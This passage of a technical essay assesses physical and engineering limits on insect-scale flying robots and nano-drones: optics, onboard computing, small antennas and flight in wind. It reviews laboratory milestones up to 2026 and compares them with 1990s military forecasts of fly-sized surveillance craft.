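Green light has a wavelength of about 0.00055 mm, so a lens 1 mm wide can resolve an angle of 0.00067 radians. At 10 m, that angle spans about 7 mm, and points closer together than this merge. A legible letter needs to be roughly five distinguishable strips high, so the camera could read a sign at 10 m only if its letters were at least 3 or 4 cm high. Software can sharpen the picture, and a neural network can add plausible detail, but the added detail comes from the network's training pictures, not the scene. Resolving finer detail requires a wider lens or a shorter distance. For example, the same lens resolves 0.7 mm at 1 m.

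The cameras that insect-scale robots could carry today are much worse than this. *TinySense* (Yu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a 78.4 mg sensor package with a camera, a gyroscope and a pressure sensor. The camera has 160 by 120 pixels and a 120-degree view, so each pixel covers about 13 cm at 10 m, some 20 times the diffraction limit of a 1 mm lens. To reduce computation, the system uses only every fourth pixel in each direction, which is enough for hovering because the camera only has to measure how fast the ground moves past. Matching a 1 mm lens over the same view would take more than 3,000 pixels in every row and a processor that could handle them.

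A small lens also gathers little light. At 100 lux, the light level of a fairly dim living room, a 1 mm lens receives about 250 photons in a hundredth of a second from a pale patch 7 mm across and 10 m away. Photons arrive at random, so this count varies by about its square root, or 6%, which appears as grain in the picture. Moonlight is about a thousand times dimmer, so in most exposures the lens would receive no photons from the patch. A 4 mm lens would collect 16 times as much light.

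A longer exposure also collects more light, but a robot moving sideways at 2 metres per second travels 2 cm in a hundredth of a second, which is enough to blur 7 mm details. Software can reduce the grain by averaging neighbouring pixels or successive frames, but this loses detail or speed and can't recover light that never entered the lens.

### Computing

Yu and colleagues limit sensing and computing to 10% of the power a robot needs to fly, because a larger share would shorten the flight too much. Their example is Robofly, a 150 mg flapping robot from the University of Washington that would draw about 200 mW from a battery, so its limit is about 20 mW. The sensor package uses about 15 mW, and they estimate that calculating the motion of the image takes another 5.5 mW, so the sensing and computing for hovering alone use up the limit. Mass is a bigger problem, because the package weighs more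 than half as much as Robofly. The team tested it on a 28 g quadcopter instead. MIT's 1.29 g robot from *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* carries its own sensors and computer, but it weighs more than eight times as much as Robofly.

Most research on computing in very small aircraft uses nano-drones, which weigh up to about 50 g. Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a review of the field, put the share of power for electronics at 5 to 15%, or roughly 100 to 200 mW. The usual test vehicle is the Crazyflie, a 27 g quadcopter that anyone can buy, and recent neural networks do a surprising amount on it:

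- Carlotti, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates*, ran a network that works out the position of a racing gate 33 times a second, on a chip that draws less than 100 mW.
- In *NanoCockpit* (2026), a network that predicts collisions ran up to 30 times a second. At 3 metres per second, the fastest speed in the test, the drone stopped at the right distance from an obstacle in three runs out of five.
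- *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026) goes beyond running a finished network. It trains a model of a three-dimensional scene on a nano-drone's chip, which uses 60 mW.

*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Ou, Lopez and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most complete demonstration, which used a Crazyflie drone with an event camera. Such a camera registers only changes in brightness, so it suffers little from motion blur. The drone reached its goal without touching anything in 14 of 17 flights through indoor obstacle courses, with no outside positioning or processing. Its network takes up 1.2 megabytes, and the team trained it in simulation in 34 minutes on one graphics card. However, the microcontroller's power budget was just under a watt, and the camera and computer board weigh 12 g, many times the mass of an insect-scale robot.

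On a nano-drone, the power drawn by sensors or the weight of the computing board is often a greater burden than the power drawn by the processor. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) describes a board on which the processor typically draws less than 100 mW, the camera 80 mW and a simple range sensor 313 mW. Zango and Lan report that a 4.4 g computing board adds only about 1.5% to the Crazyflie's power consumption for electronics but shortens its flight by 22%, mainly because of its weight.

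Software has already overcome much of the computing limit without any change of chip. Zango and Lan trace the history of DroNet, a network that steers a drone and estimates the chance of a collision. It originally needed a processor that used tens of watts. Engineers moved it to an eight-core chip using 64 to 272 mW by storing its weights as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and it ran at 6 to 18 frames a second. Later versions used 8-bit numbers and far fewer weights, and reached 135 to 160 frames a second. Storing weights as smaller numbers (quantisation) and removing weights (pruning) are the main forms of model compression. A very small network may perform poorly in places unlike those in its training data, but the loss from compression can be slight. Carlotti and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they converted their network to 8-bit numbers.

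Compression also works for flight control at insect scale. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) controlled a 750 mg robot with a neural network of 128 neurons per layer, running on a desktop computer. Cutting the network to 8 neurons per layer reduced the computation more than 90-fold. The robot's position error more than doubled, but it still flew stably. Hsiao and colleagues expect a network of that size to run on a chip weighing tens of milligrams.

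Navigation may need little memory as well. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026), a drone made a short learning flight around its home, then flew away and returned using a rough estimate of its own movements. Near home, a 3.4-kilobyte neural network used camera images to correct the accumulated error. The drone got back to within half a metre of home after every flight of 30 to 110 m. It carried a Raspberry Pi 4, a much larger computer than such a network requires.

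Computing is still far from its physical limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while the chip that Carlotti and colleagues used takes around 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over a hundred million times as much. Making more efficient chips requires factories, but developing better neural networks for existing chips requires only skill and computer time, and anyone can copy the networks for free. Advanced AI could supply much of that skill, which makes computing the most intelligence-limited of the four functions.

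Carlotti and colleagues' chip has too little memory to run an advanced AI. It has 1.5 MB of its own memory and 32 MB of working memory beside it, whereas a language model with a billion weights would take up about 1,000 MB even at 8 bits per weight. A tiny drone can run narrow skills that a large model helped to design, but it would need a radio link to consult the large model in flight.

### Communicating

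A simple antenna works well when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. At 2.4 GHz, the frequency used by Bluetooth and much Wi-Fi, that length is 31 mm, longer than a bumblebee's wingspan. Drew and colleagues planned to run such an antenna along the fuselage of their proposed 216 mg aeroplane.

A much shorter antenna stores a lot of energy in the fields around it and radiates only a little in each cycle. Engineers describe this with a number called Q, which is 2π times the stored energy divided by the energy lost per cycle. The usable bandwidth is roughly the frequency divided by Q. For a lossless antenna that fits inside a sphere of radius a, the Chu limit gives the lowest possible Q:

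Q = 1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka), where k = 2π/λ

*Understanding the bandwidth limitations of small antennas* (2012) traces the study of these limits to a 1947 paper by Harold Wheeler and notes that researchers have since derived bounds for antennas of any shape, so no choice of shape avoids a bandwidth limit.

An antenna 1 cm across has a Q of at least 67 at 2.4 GHz, which allows a bandwidth of up to about 36 MHz. That is enough for a low-power radio, whose channels are a few megahertz wide. For an antenna 5 mm across, the bandwidth falls below 5 MHz. Lower frequencies pass through walls and foliage more easily but are much harder to use with such small antennas. At 433 MHz, the 1 cm antenna's bandwidth would be only about 40 kHz.

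Designers can widen the band by adding resistance, but the resistance turns power into heat. Very short antennas waste power even without added resistance, because their radiation resistance, which represents the power that leaves as radio waves, is very low. For a straight 1 cm antenna fed in the middle, it is about 1.3 ohms at 2.4 GHz and 0.04 ohms at 433 MHz. If the metal and tuning parts add 1 ohm, a figure chosen for illustration, the antenna radiates 56% of its power at 2.4 GHz and 4% at 433 MHz. Range in open air varies with the square root of radiated power, so at 433 MHz the antenna reaches a fifth as far as a lossless one.

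Distance is a harder problem for small drones than antenna size. Morris (2002), in *Miniature Spy Planes*, notes that transmission power rises with the square of the distance, whatever the size of the aircraft. A link that needs 10 mW at 100 m needs 1 W at 1 km, about ten times what a bumblebee uses to hover. Morris suggests lower data rates, short bursts, relays and directional antennas. He also warns that a tiny aircraft may need a ground antenna so large that the whole system is bigger than one built around a larger aircraft.

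Drones in a swarm can save a lot of power by passing messages over short distances to their neighbours. Drew and colleagues estimated in 2017 that hundreds of small aircraft could broadcast their positions to each other using about 0.1 mW each. Sending pictures at the maximum rate would take at least 10 mW, half of Robofly's power budget for sensing and computing.

The drones in a swarm also have to share radio capacity. In the network that Drew and colleagues describe, a 100-byte message takes about 4 milliseconds, so a hundred drones sharing one channel could each send two or three messages a second. One uncompressed picture from Yu and colleagues' camera would occupy the channel for about 0.8 seconds. Software that lets a drone recognise an obstacle itself reduces this traffic, because the drone can send a few bytes instead of a picture. Progress in onboard computing therefore partly makes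 up for a weak radio.

### Flying in wind

Hsiao and colleagues' robot reached 1.97 metres per second, more than five times the previous best for a robot under a gram. They estimate from simulations that it could exceed 3 metres per second without its power wire and with more room. A person can just feel a light breeze of about 2 to 3 metres per second on the face, and a wind of 5 metres per second keeps leaves and twigs moving. According to Morris, a typical early MAV was supposed to operate in a wind of 20 miles per hour, or 9 metres per second.

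A drone's velocity over the ground is the vector sum of its velocity through the air and the wind's velocity. If the wind is faster than the drone, no control program can hold the drone in place or move it upwind. A drone with a top speed of 2 metres per second in a 5 metre-per-second wind drifts at least 180 m downwind every minute. It can steer, but its path always stays within about 24 degrees of straight downwind. A wind slower than the drone still reduces how far it can fly upwind, which matters when flights are short. In three minutes, a drone flying at 3 metres per second into a 2 metre-per-second wind covers 180 m, compared with 540 m in still air.

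Small craft have a harder time reaching high speeds. If a craft shrinks without changing shape, its weight falls faster than its frontal area, so its top speed at a given tilt falls in proportion to the square root of its length. This is not an absolute barrier, because stronger actuators and lower drag would raise the speed, and bumblebees fly at several metres per second.

Control matters more when the drone is faster than the wind but gusts keep pushing it off course. A gust accelerates a light craft more than a heavy one of the same shape, so a small drone must correct its course quickly. Hsiao and colleagues' robot repeated sharp back-and-forth manoeuvres in a wind of 1.6 metres per second, about its own sustained speed, with an average error of 4.6 cm. When the team reduced its corrections to 50 a second in still air, the error rose more than fivefold and many flights failed. The robot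 relied on external power, motion-tracking cameras and computers throughout, so the tests show that good control can keep an insect-scale body close to its course in wind, but not that such a robot could fly outdoors.

Another approach is to let the controller adjust itself in flight. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) argues that common control methods suit these robots poorly because the forces disturbing the robots are unknown and keep changing. The CIA's dragonfly-sized aircraft failed in the 1970s because it was too hard to steer in crosswinds.

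Wind also makes it harder for a drone to see. On long outdoor flights, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues' drone found its way home 80% of the time in light wind but only 50% when the wind averaged over 5 metres per second, though they made only four or five flights in each condition. The drone was powerful enough to fly in the stronger wind, but failed mainly because of sun glare and because leaning into the wind tilted its camera, a problem that better software could probably reduce. Software could also plan routes through sheltered places or wait for calmer weather, but a drone that must wait is much less useful than forecasts about such drones suggest.

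| Function | Limit | Kind of limit | What better software can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing | A 1 mm lens resolves 7 mm at 10 m and gathers little light; today's tiny cameras resolve far less | Physical bound for the lens; component limit for the camera | Reduce grain and blur, but not add true detail beyond the diffraction limit |
| Computing | About 20 mW for sensing and computing on a 150 mg robot, 100–200 mW for electronics on a nano-drone | Mostly design; component limit for the mass and efficiency of chips | Fit more skills onto the same chip |
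| Communicating | Short antennas lose bandwidth or efficiency; power rises with the square of distance | Physical bound for a given antenna size, frequency and range | Send less data and relay it through neighbours |
| Flying in wind | A drone cannot hold its position in wind faster than its top speed | Physical bound once the top speed is fixed; component limit for the top speed itself | Correct for gusts and choose calmer routes |

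## Laboratory experiments: what insect-scale robots have achieved

To fly outdoors on its own, a robot has to carry an energy source, sensors, a computer and some means of steering, and its wings and actuators have to last. No robot under a gram has yet met all these requirements at once. Builders have made progress by leaving things off, so a robot that holds a record in one respect usually lacks something else. For most of the field's history, they left off the battery.

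### Early flights without a wire

The first wireless flights were very short. In 2018 RoboFly lifted off on power from a laser beam and flew for less than a tenth of a second, according to Lu and colleagues. A Harvard team did better a year later with the RoboBee X-Wing, a four-winged robot with piezoelectric actuators and a wingspan of 3.5 cm (Jafferis, Helbling and colleagues, 2019, *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*). The robot alone weighs 90 mg. Commercial lithium batteries weighed more than four times as much, and lighter custom-made ones hadn't yet shown enough power, so the team used solar cells.

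The robot's six solar cells produce about 46 mW in full sun, but it needed a peak of 150 mW, so the team used lamps about three times as bright as the sun. The robot flew for about half a second and rose at most 12 cm before it left the light. It had no sensors or active control, so the team kept it upright by matching its parts carefully and placing its centre of mass level with the point where the wings' forces act. The solar cells, drive circuit and supports brought the total mass to 259 mg.

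*Habitat-Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots*, a 2026 review, describes a 1.8 g robot from a group at Toyota that took off on power from a radio beam. A later version weighed 2.1 g and carried a battery. According to Lu and colleagues, both stayed in the air for less than a second.

*Sunlight-powered sustained flight of an ultralight micro aerial vehicle* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes CoulombFly, the first MAV to keep flying on natural sunlight alone. It weighs 4.21 g and has a single 10 cm propeller. Aircraft under 10 g generally fly for no more than ten minutes, but CoulombFly flew for an hour in an endurance test without losing performance, according to Nature Asia.

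CoulombFly is also efficient. Its propulsion system lifts 30.7 g per watt, so it needs about 137 mW to hover. That is little more than twice the minimum of about 60 mW that momentum theory gives for its mass and propeller. However, the propeller is four times as wide as a bumblebee's wingspan, and the motor, which uses electric fields instead of magnets, needs a high voltage. New Atlas reports that a circuit raises the solar cells' 4.5 volts to about 9,000, and that the aircraft carries little else.

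The robot at the other extreme, from the University of California, Berkeley, weighs 21 mg and has a wingspan of 9.4 mm. Sui, Yue and colleagues report in *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots* (2025) that it can hover, change course and recover from collisions. Of the robots described here, it is by far the closest to a mosquito in mass. Its total mass is almost exactly what Karpelson and colleagues set aside for sensors and control chips alone in their 2010 model. The Berkeley robot carries no battery. ZME Science explains that an external magnetic field drives it and its spin keeps it upright, so it can fly only where someone has set up the field.

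In ASME's *Untethered Minirobot Takes to the Air*, one of the builders suggests that a smaller version might run on radio waves or ambient magnetic fields, because magnetic force varies with the cube of the robot's length and drag with its surface area. By those laws, though, the force shrinks faster than the drag, so it isn't clear why a weaker field would be enough for a smaller robot.

### How long the parts last

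Wear was a separate obstacle that a bigger battery would not have removed. An insect's wing hinge contains resilin, a rubbery protein that can survive about 300 million cycles of bending. Robot hinges use polyimide, a plastic film that lasts about 300,000 cycles. At 330 wingbeats per second, the film lasts 15 minutes at best, and poorly placed stress can tear it much sooner. Most robots under a gram could therefore hover for less than 10 seconds and needed frequent repairs.

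Kim, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Acrobatics at the insect-scale*, traced the damage to twisting and sideways loads and redesigned their 750 mg robot to reduce them. The old, short wing hinge tore after about 200 seconds of flapping. The new one runs along the whole wing, and its peak stress in simulation was more than a thousand times lower. The robot then hovered for 1,000 seconds, more than 100 times longer than earlier robots, according to MIT News.

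After that, the actuators wore out first. The robot flaps its wings with dielectric elastomer actuators, artificial muscles made from layers of soft rubber and electrode that change shape under a voltage. During the long flight, the voltage one muscle needed to do the same work rose from 1,720 to 1,850 volts, and the muscle didn't recover after cooling down. Kim and colleagues estimate that another redesign could extend flight time by a factor of two to five. They expect further improvements to come from new materials and manufacturing processes.

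The robot drew its power through a wire, so its 1,000-second flight shows that it is durable but not that it could carry enough energy to fly that long. It produces 9.4 millinewtons of lift per watt, so it needs about 0.78 W to hover, or about 780 joules for 1,000 seconds. At the 450 kJ/kg that Karpelson and colleagues assumed, a battery storing that much energy would weigh 1.7 g, more than twice as much as the robot.

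Still, the improvement shows how much a better design can do with the same materials, since the new hinge is also polyimide film. The old hinge's shape caused most of the problem, but before the redesign an assessor might reasonably have blamed the film for flights of only a few seconds and called longer flights hardware-limited.

### What learned control changed

Hsiao and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what better software can do. They flew a 750 mg robot based on Kim and colleagues' design, but with a new controller. Because the hardware was so similar, most of the difference in performance is probably due to the controller.

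To build the controller, they first made an expert program that repeatedly predicts how the robot will move and chooses the best forces within the actuators' limits. This program works well but takes too much computation to run in real time, so they trained a small neural network to imitate it. To make the training efficient, they worked out a "tube" around each planned path, a region the robot should stay within despite disturbances, and generated extra training examples from inside it. The final training stage typically needed about ten demonstrations. On a desktop computer, the network chooses each command in a few microseconds, fast enough for 1,000 updates per second.

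| Measure | Earlier controller | Learned controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top speed along a planned path | 0.36 m/s | 1.97 m/s |
| Peak acceleration | About 3.3 m/s² | 11.7 m/s² |
| Most body flips in one flight | 2 | 10, in 11 seconds |
| Longest hover | 1,000 seconds | No gain reported |

The increase in speed somewhat overstates how much the physical abilities of Kim and colleagues' robot changed. The robot had already climbed at 1 metre per second under its old controller. The new controller let it use more of its existing speed on planned paths.

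The robot can produce lift of about 2.2 times its weight, so if it tilts to accelerate sideways without losing height, its acceleration can reach at most √(2.2² − 1) times that of gravity, or about 19 m/s². The earlier controller reached about a sixth of this limit and the learned one about three fifths. By this rough estimate, a perfect controller could improve on the learned one by about two thirds. Going beyond the limit would require stronger actuators or a lighter robot.

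The controller also compensated for imprecise manufacturing. When Hsiao and colleagues introduced a 33% error into the conversion from commands to forces, the robot still completed its manoeuvres, though its position error nearly doubled. They think this could let operators fly several robots without painstakingly calibrating each one. Sarah Bergbreiter, an outside engineer quoted by MIT AeroAstro, was impressed that the robot flipped precisely despite large fabrication tolerances and a power wire that wrapped around it.

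None of this made the robot fly for longer. The power needed to hover depends mainly on the wings and muscles, and a controller can only avoid wasteful movements or drive the muscles a little more efficiently. Kim and colleagues suggest that an adaptive controller could also reduce the drift caused by worn muscles. These gains would be useful, but the robot would still need its power wire.

### Sensors and a computer on board

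In February 2026, engineers from MIT and Cornell removed the need for tracking cameras and an external computer. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* describes a robot that hovers using only its own sensors and processor. Until then, the smallest aircraft that could do this was an 18 g quadcopter.

The team started from the 750 mg design and made the muscles one and a half times as long, which raised the maximum lift of each of the four wing modules from 410 to 600 mg. The bare robot weighs 1.05 g. It carries 244 mg of electronics, which bring the total to 1.29 g:

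- a 14 mg sensor for rotation and acceleration
- a 13 mg range sensor that measures height
- a 90 mg optical sensor that measures how fast the ground moves past
- a 7 mg microcontroller, with circuit boards and other components making up the rest

The sensors are commercial products, but it was difficult to choose a combination that was light and accurate enough, limit vibration and build a robot strong enough to carry the sensors. The electronics draw at most 120 mW, compared with 2.04 W for the muscles. Flight control uses only about a quarter of one of the microcontroller's two cores, which leaves capacity for simple route planning.

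The team first tested the robot with the sensors on board and a desktop computer doing the calculations. It hovered for 12 seconds, and its estimated position drifted by about 2 cm on average. In a longer test, a person with a joystick guided it around obstacles for 30 seconds, outside the range of the tracking cameras, and landed it on a sunflower. With the microcontroller also on board, the robot hovered for 10 seconds with an average position error of about 2 cm, and in another flight it moved between two points 30 cm apart.

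Its top speed in that last test was about 20 cm per second, a tenth of what Hsiao and colleagues' robot reached with external cameras. In *Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages*, Hedrick, Gupta and Jayaram (2026) say that fast manoeuvres at this scale still depend on such cameras. They have built sensors into a robot's actuators and wing hinges to measure the wing's two main angles, which they do to within about 0.4 and 2.4 degrees. The sensors can already detect when a wing hits something and might eventually help a robot estimate its own motion more accurately.

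The 1.29 g robot still receives its drive voltage through a wire. The team estimates that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 g, so the robot would have to be 15 to 35% larger. If that percentage refers to length, and the bare robot's mass grows with its volume, the complete machine would weigh roughly 3 to 4 g. This is around twenty times as much as a bumblebee worker and well above the usual limit for an insect-scale robot.

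### What the power figures imply

The robot's muscles draw 2.04 W, roughly 40 times what its wings need in theory. Kim and colleagues' robot has four wings, each 1.4 cm long, which sweep back and forth through 41 degrees and together cover about 2.8 cm². Holding up 1.29 g with that area takes at least 54 mW. The newer robot's transmission turns the same muscle movement into a wider stroke. If its wings are the same length but sweep through 60 degrees, the minimum is about 45 mW.

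Some of that gap is due to the wings. A bumblebee's wings use about four times the ideal power, so if the robot's wings were equally efficient, they would need about 200 mW. The muscles and transmission would then account for the remaining factor of ten. This split is a guess, but Kim and colleagues report that their robot produces about a fifth as much lift per watt as robots with piezoelectric actuators, which also suggests that the muscles are inefficient.

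On this estimate, the robot would draw about half a watt even with perfect wings. A designer could also lower the ideal power by making the wings sweep a larger area, but Kim and colleagues had reduced the stroke to protect the flexible joints in the transmission. The joint materials therefore partly limit the wing design, and an AI system asked to improve the wings would face the same limit unless it could also find a better joint.

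The power figures also show how long the robot could fly on a battery. A 0.5 g battery with 450 kJ/kg stores 225 joules. The table below adds the main burdens one at a time. It assumes that the wings stay the same, so the power needed to hover rises in proportion to mass^1.5, and that the voltage circuit is 45% efficient, like Lu and colleagues'.

| What the calculation includes | Power from the battery | Flight time |
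| --- | --- | --- |
| Muscles only | 2.04 W | 110 seconds |
| Sensors and computer as well | 2.16 W | 104 seconds |
| The weight of the battery as well | 3.4 W | 65 seconds |
| Losses in the voltage circuit as well | 7.5 W | 30 seconds |

Even 30 seconds is optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the weight of the voltage circuit. The circuit would have to supply the muscles with well over 1,000 volts (Lu and colleagues' circuit produces about 300) and handle the energy that the muscles return on every stroke. In Kim and colleagues' smaller robot, that returned energy amounts to 2.9 W on top of the power consumed.

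The battery probably couldn't supply the power in any case. Drawing 7.5 W from a 0.5 g battery requires 15 W per gram. Jafferis and colleagues cite small commercial batteries rated at about 1.2 W per gram, which had delivered more than 3 W per gram in other small robots. Even the most favourable row in the table requires 4.1 W per gram. This robot is therefore limited first by how quickly a battery can release energy, and second by how much it stores. A heavier battery would help with both, so the robot would have to be larger.

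### Parts that don't shrink

Robots that carry their own battery, sensors and computer have usually been much heavier. One example is AirPulse, the butterfly-inspired robot in *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control*. The robot can climb and turn without a wire or tracking cameras, but it weighs 26 g and its wingspan of about 60 cm is much larger than a real butterfly's.

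Its designers tried to shrink a prototype of about 50 g. If every part had scaled with the wings, a robot 0.7 times as long would have weighed about 17 g. The fixed sizes of the servos, control board and battery prevented that, and the designers had to adjust the wings and body by trial and error. They call this a "component-level scaling floor" and argue that going much smaller will require new actuators and power sources.

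Other kinds of aircraft are much lighter than AirPulse. Jafferis and colleagues noted in 2019 that quadcopters of about 7 g, with motors and a battery, could already fly for around five minutes. AirPulse uses a servo for each pair of wings, and even a light servo is heavy compared with an insect.

### A battery on board

In October 2026, a robot weighing under a gram finally flew for minutes on its own battery. Lu and colleagues at China's National University of Defence Technology built the robot, which weighs 984 mg with its battery and electronics and has a wingspan of 6.8 cm. The university had shown a much smaller flapping robot on television the year before.

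The robot's four piezoelectric actuators form a cross, and opposite pairs vibrate like the prongs of a tuning fork. Their movements largely cancel out, so less energy goes into shaking the body and more into flapping the wings. The airframe and actuators weigh 389 mg and can lift up to 1,850 mg, 2.55 times as much as the team's earlier design with two actuators in a line.

To save weight, all four actuators share one drive signal, so the robot can't steer by flapping one wing harder than another. A light cylinder of plastic film on a 7 cm arm helps keep the robot upright by catching the air when it tips and pushing it back. The robot therefore needs no sensors or software to control its tilt, but the cylinder probably also makes it easier for wind to push around. A range sensor measures height, and an operator sends commands by Bluetooth.

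The flight time of more than 240 seconds comes from a test at low power without height control. The robot rose to the laboratory ceiling, which kept it at a nearly constant height. With height control, its average power use rose from about 400 to 634 mW, and battery tests at that level suggest about 125 seconds of flight. In an actual flight with height control, the robot hovered at about 50 cm for more than a minute. It slowly turned on its axis throughout, and nothing on board measured or corrected its horizontal position. At higher power, it climbed more than 10 m before the ceiling and the range of the Bluetooth link stopped it.

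These limitations matter, but the result changes what one should conclude from the earlier robots. Lu and colleagues' battery stores less energy per gram than Karpelson and colleagues assumed in 2010, and their actuators use a known piezoelectric ceramic. The advance came mainly from a better arrangement of actuators, a more efficient circuit and a stabiliser that needs no computing. A one-minute battery flight at this mass was therefore not hardware-limited in September 2026, at least for a well-equipped laboratory.

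Much of the difference from the MIT robot comes from the choice of actuator. At full power, Lu and colleagues' actuators lift about 9.1 mg per milliwatt. After circuit losses, the whole system still lifts 3.1 mg per milliwatt, about five times as much as the 1.29 g robot's muscles. But the soft muscles survive collisions well, and designers can enlarge them more easily than thin ceramic strips.

Based on mass alone, it looks possible to combine the battery flight with the onboard sensing. Adding the 244 mg sensor package to Lu and colleagues' robot would bring it to about 1.23 g, slightly less than it can lift even at its low-power setting. At full power, its lift would be 1.5 times its weight, above the 1.3 that the MIT and Cornell team considers necessary for accurate flight. With the extra weight and the sensors' power use, the battery might last a little over a minute. But steering would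 require separate signals for the robot's actuators, and therefore a heavier circuit.

A gram-scale robot that flies for about a minute with its own battery, sensors and steering may therefore be intelligence-limited for the few laboratories that can already make the parts. They would need an excellent design and a lot of testing, but probably no new kind of battery or actuator. A half-hour outdoor flight would be much harder, because with Lu and colleagues' battery the robot would have to use less than a seventh as much power as it does in its longest flight, and even less if it had to fly against the wind.

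Manufacturing would be the harder problem for most other actors. Jafferis and colleagues wound their own transformers and placed the circuit components by hand. Kim and colleagues assembled each airframe by hand from 12 carbon-fibre parts. Lu and colleagues laser-cut plastic films a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and aligned them precisely to make the wings. An AI system could explain these methods, but the user would still need the equipment, materials and practice.

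The table below credits each of the eight advances to the part of the work where most of the improvement occurred. The boundaries between these parts are approximate, and skilled designers produced all eight advances. Better control was the main cause of two, neither of which was an increase in flight time.

| Robot | Mass | Energy source | Flight time | What it left off | Main source of the advance |
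| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboBee X-Wing (2019) | 259 mg | Solar cells under bright lamps | About 0.5 seconds | Battery, sensors, active control | Energy source and actuators |
| CoulombFly (2024) | 4.21 g | Solar cells in sunlight | 1 hour | Battery and almost all other equipment | Actuator: an electrostatic motor |
| Berkeley's magnetic flyer (2025) | 21 mg | External magnetic field | – | Battery | Energy source, moved off the robot |
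| MIT's durable robot (2025) | 750 mg | Wire | 1,000 seconds | Battery, sensors, computer | Manufacture: longer-lasting hinges and joints |
| MIT's robot with learned control (2025) | 750 mg | Wire | 11 seconds, with ten flips | Battery, sensors, computer | Control |
| MIT and Cornell's sensing robot (2026) | 1.29 g | Wire | 10 seconds; 30 with an external computer | Battery, voltage circuit | Sensing, with larger actuators |
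| AirPulse (2026) | 26 g | Battery | – | Small size: its wingspan is 60 cm | Control |
| Lu and colleagues' robot (2026) | 984 mg | Battery | Over 240 seconds; about 125 estimated with height control | Steering and horizontal position sensing | Actuators and drive circuit |

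## Observation: small drones in service and the forecasts of the 1990s

In 2026, Lu and colleagues' robot flew for four minutes on its own battery. In 1992, a workshop of defence and technology experts had estimated that a robot of almost the same weight could hover for nearly five hours. Enough time has passed to check that forecast and several others from the same period, and to compare them with the small drones that armies bought.

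### RAND's fly on the wall

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US armed forces, held the workshop for the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA. The 93 participants looked for technologies that could transform warfare within 20 years. *Future Technology-Driven Revolutions in Military Operations* (Hundley and Gritton, 1994) describes one of the participants' favourite ideas, a fly-sized vehicle called the "Fly on the Wall". Hundreds or thousands of these vehicles would carry sensors onto a battlefield. The participants were keen on tiny sensors but found no compelling case for tiny weapons.

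RAND scientist Bruno Augenstein used momentum theory to calculate that a 1 g craft whose wings sweep 25 cm² would need an ideal hovering power of 14 mW. He doubled this to about 30 mW to cover all the losses between the battery and the air. He assumed that the battery made up a third of the craft's mass and stored 1.6 MJ/kg, the top of the range that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had measured for experimental thin-film lithium cells. Such a battery would hold 530 joules, enough to hover for 4.9 hours.

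Lu and colleagues' robot matches this imaginary craft so closely in mass and battery share that the two make a direct comparison.

| | RAND's estimate, 1992 | Lu and colleagues' robot, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total mass | 1 g | 0.984 g |
| Battery's share of the mass | 33% | 36% |
| Battery's specific energy | 1.6 MJ/kg | 0.38 MJ/kg |
| Power drawn from the battery | 30 mW | About 400 mW |
| Flight time | 4.9 hours | Just over 4 minutes |

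The estimate was too high by a factor of about 70. With a battery as good as RAND assumed, the real robot could fly for about 23 minutes. If it drew only 30 mW, it could fly for more than an hour on the battery it has. So the forecasters overestimated the battery, but their bigger mistake was underestimating the losses in wings, actuators and electronics.

Augenstein compared his power figure with values for hovering hummingbirds and large insects, which work out at 9 to 26 W/kg, close to his own result. He thought his estimates "might well be on the conservative side". The animal values must be for the mechanical power of flight, because a hovering bumblebee burns fuel at about 559 W/kg. A robot that drew 30 W/kg from its battery would use about one-nineteenth as much power per kilogram as the bee.

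The workshop also expected everything except flight to need almost no power. It calculated that a radio sending 1,000 bits a second over 1 km to a 10 cm dish would need 25 billionths of a watt, and guessed that sensors and navigation would need about as little. The sensors and computer on MIT and Cornell's 1.29 g robot draw up to 120 mW, four times the power RAND allotted for hovering.

Some of the workshop's other judgements proved more accurate. It named stabilisation and navigation as a major challenge, and they remained one for three decades. It also warned that the craft would have to be made as cheaply as microchips, not by hand like "Swiss watches". Laboratories that build insect-scale robots still do much of the assembly by hand. However, the workshop saw no real problems with materials, and the wing hinges of many robots tore within minutes.

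The forecast became bolder as people repeated it. Hundley and Gritton's full report calls the calculation an "existence proof" and says it is not a definitive design. Their short summary, *The Fly on the Wall and the Jedi Knight* (1994), gives the five-hour figure without that warning. By 1996, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were describing the study as projecting that aircraft with a 1 cm wingspan would be feasible in ten years. Augenstein's sums don't support a wingspan that small, because wings that sweep 25 cm² cover a circle more than 5 cm across. A 1 g craft whose wings swept a circle only 1 cm across would need about 70 mW even in theory, five times his ideal figure.

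The forecast failed whichever date one uses. Ten years after the workshop, no robot of this size could fly on its own power, and the first wireless take-off came 26 years after the workshop.

### Lincoln Laboratory and the six-inch aircraft

The Lincoln Laboratory engineers had read the RAND study and asked the more modest question of how small a useful aircraft someone could build within two or three years by extending existing technology. In *Micro Air Vehicles for Optical Surveillance*, Davis, Kosicki and colleagues (1996) concluded that wingspans of 7.4 to 15 cm were feasible. Their smallest concept weighed 10.5 g. For more detailed study, they chose a 15 cm aeroplane that would carry a camera at 10 to 15 metres per second for 20 to 60 minutes.

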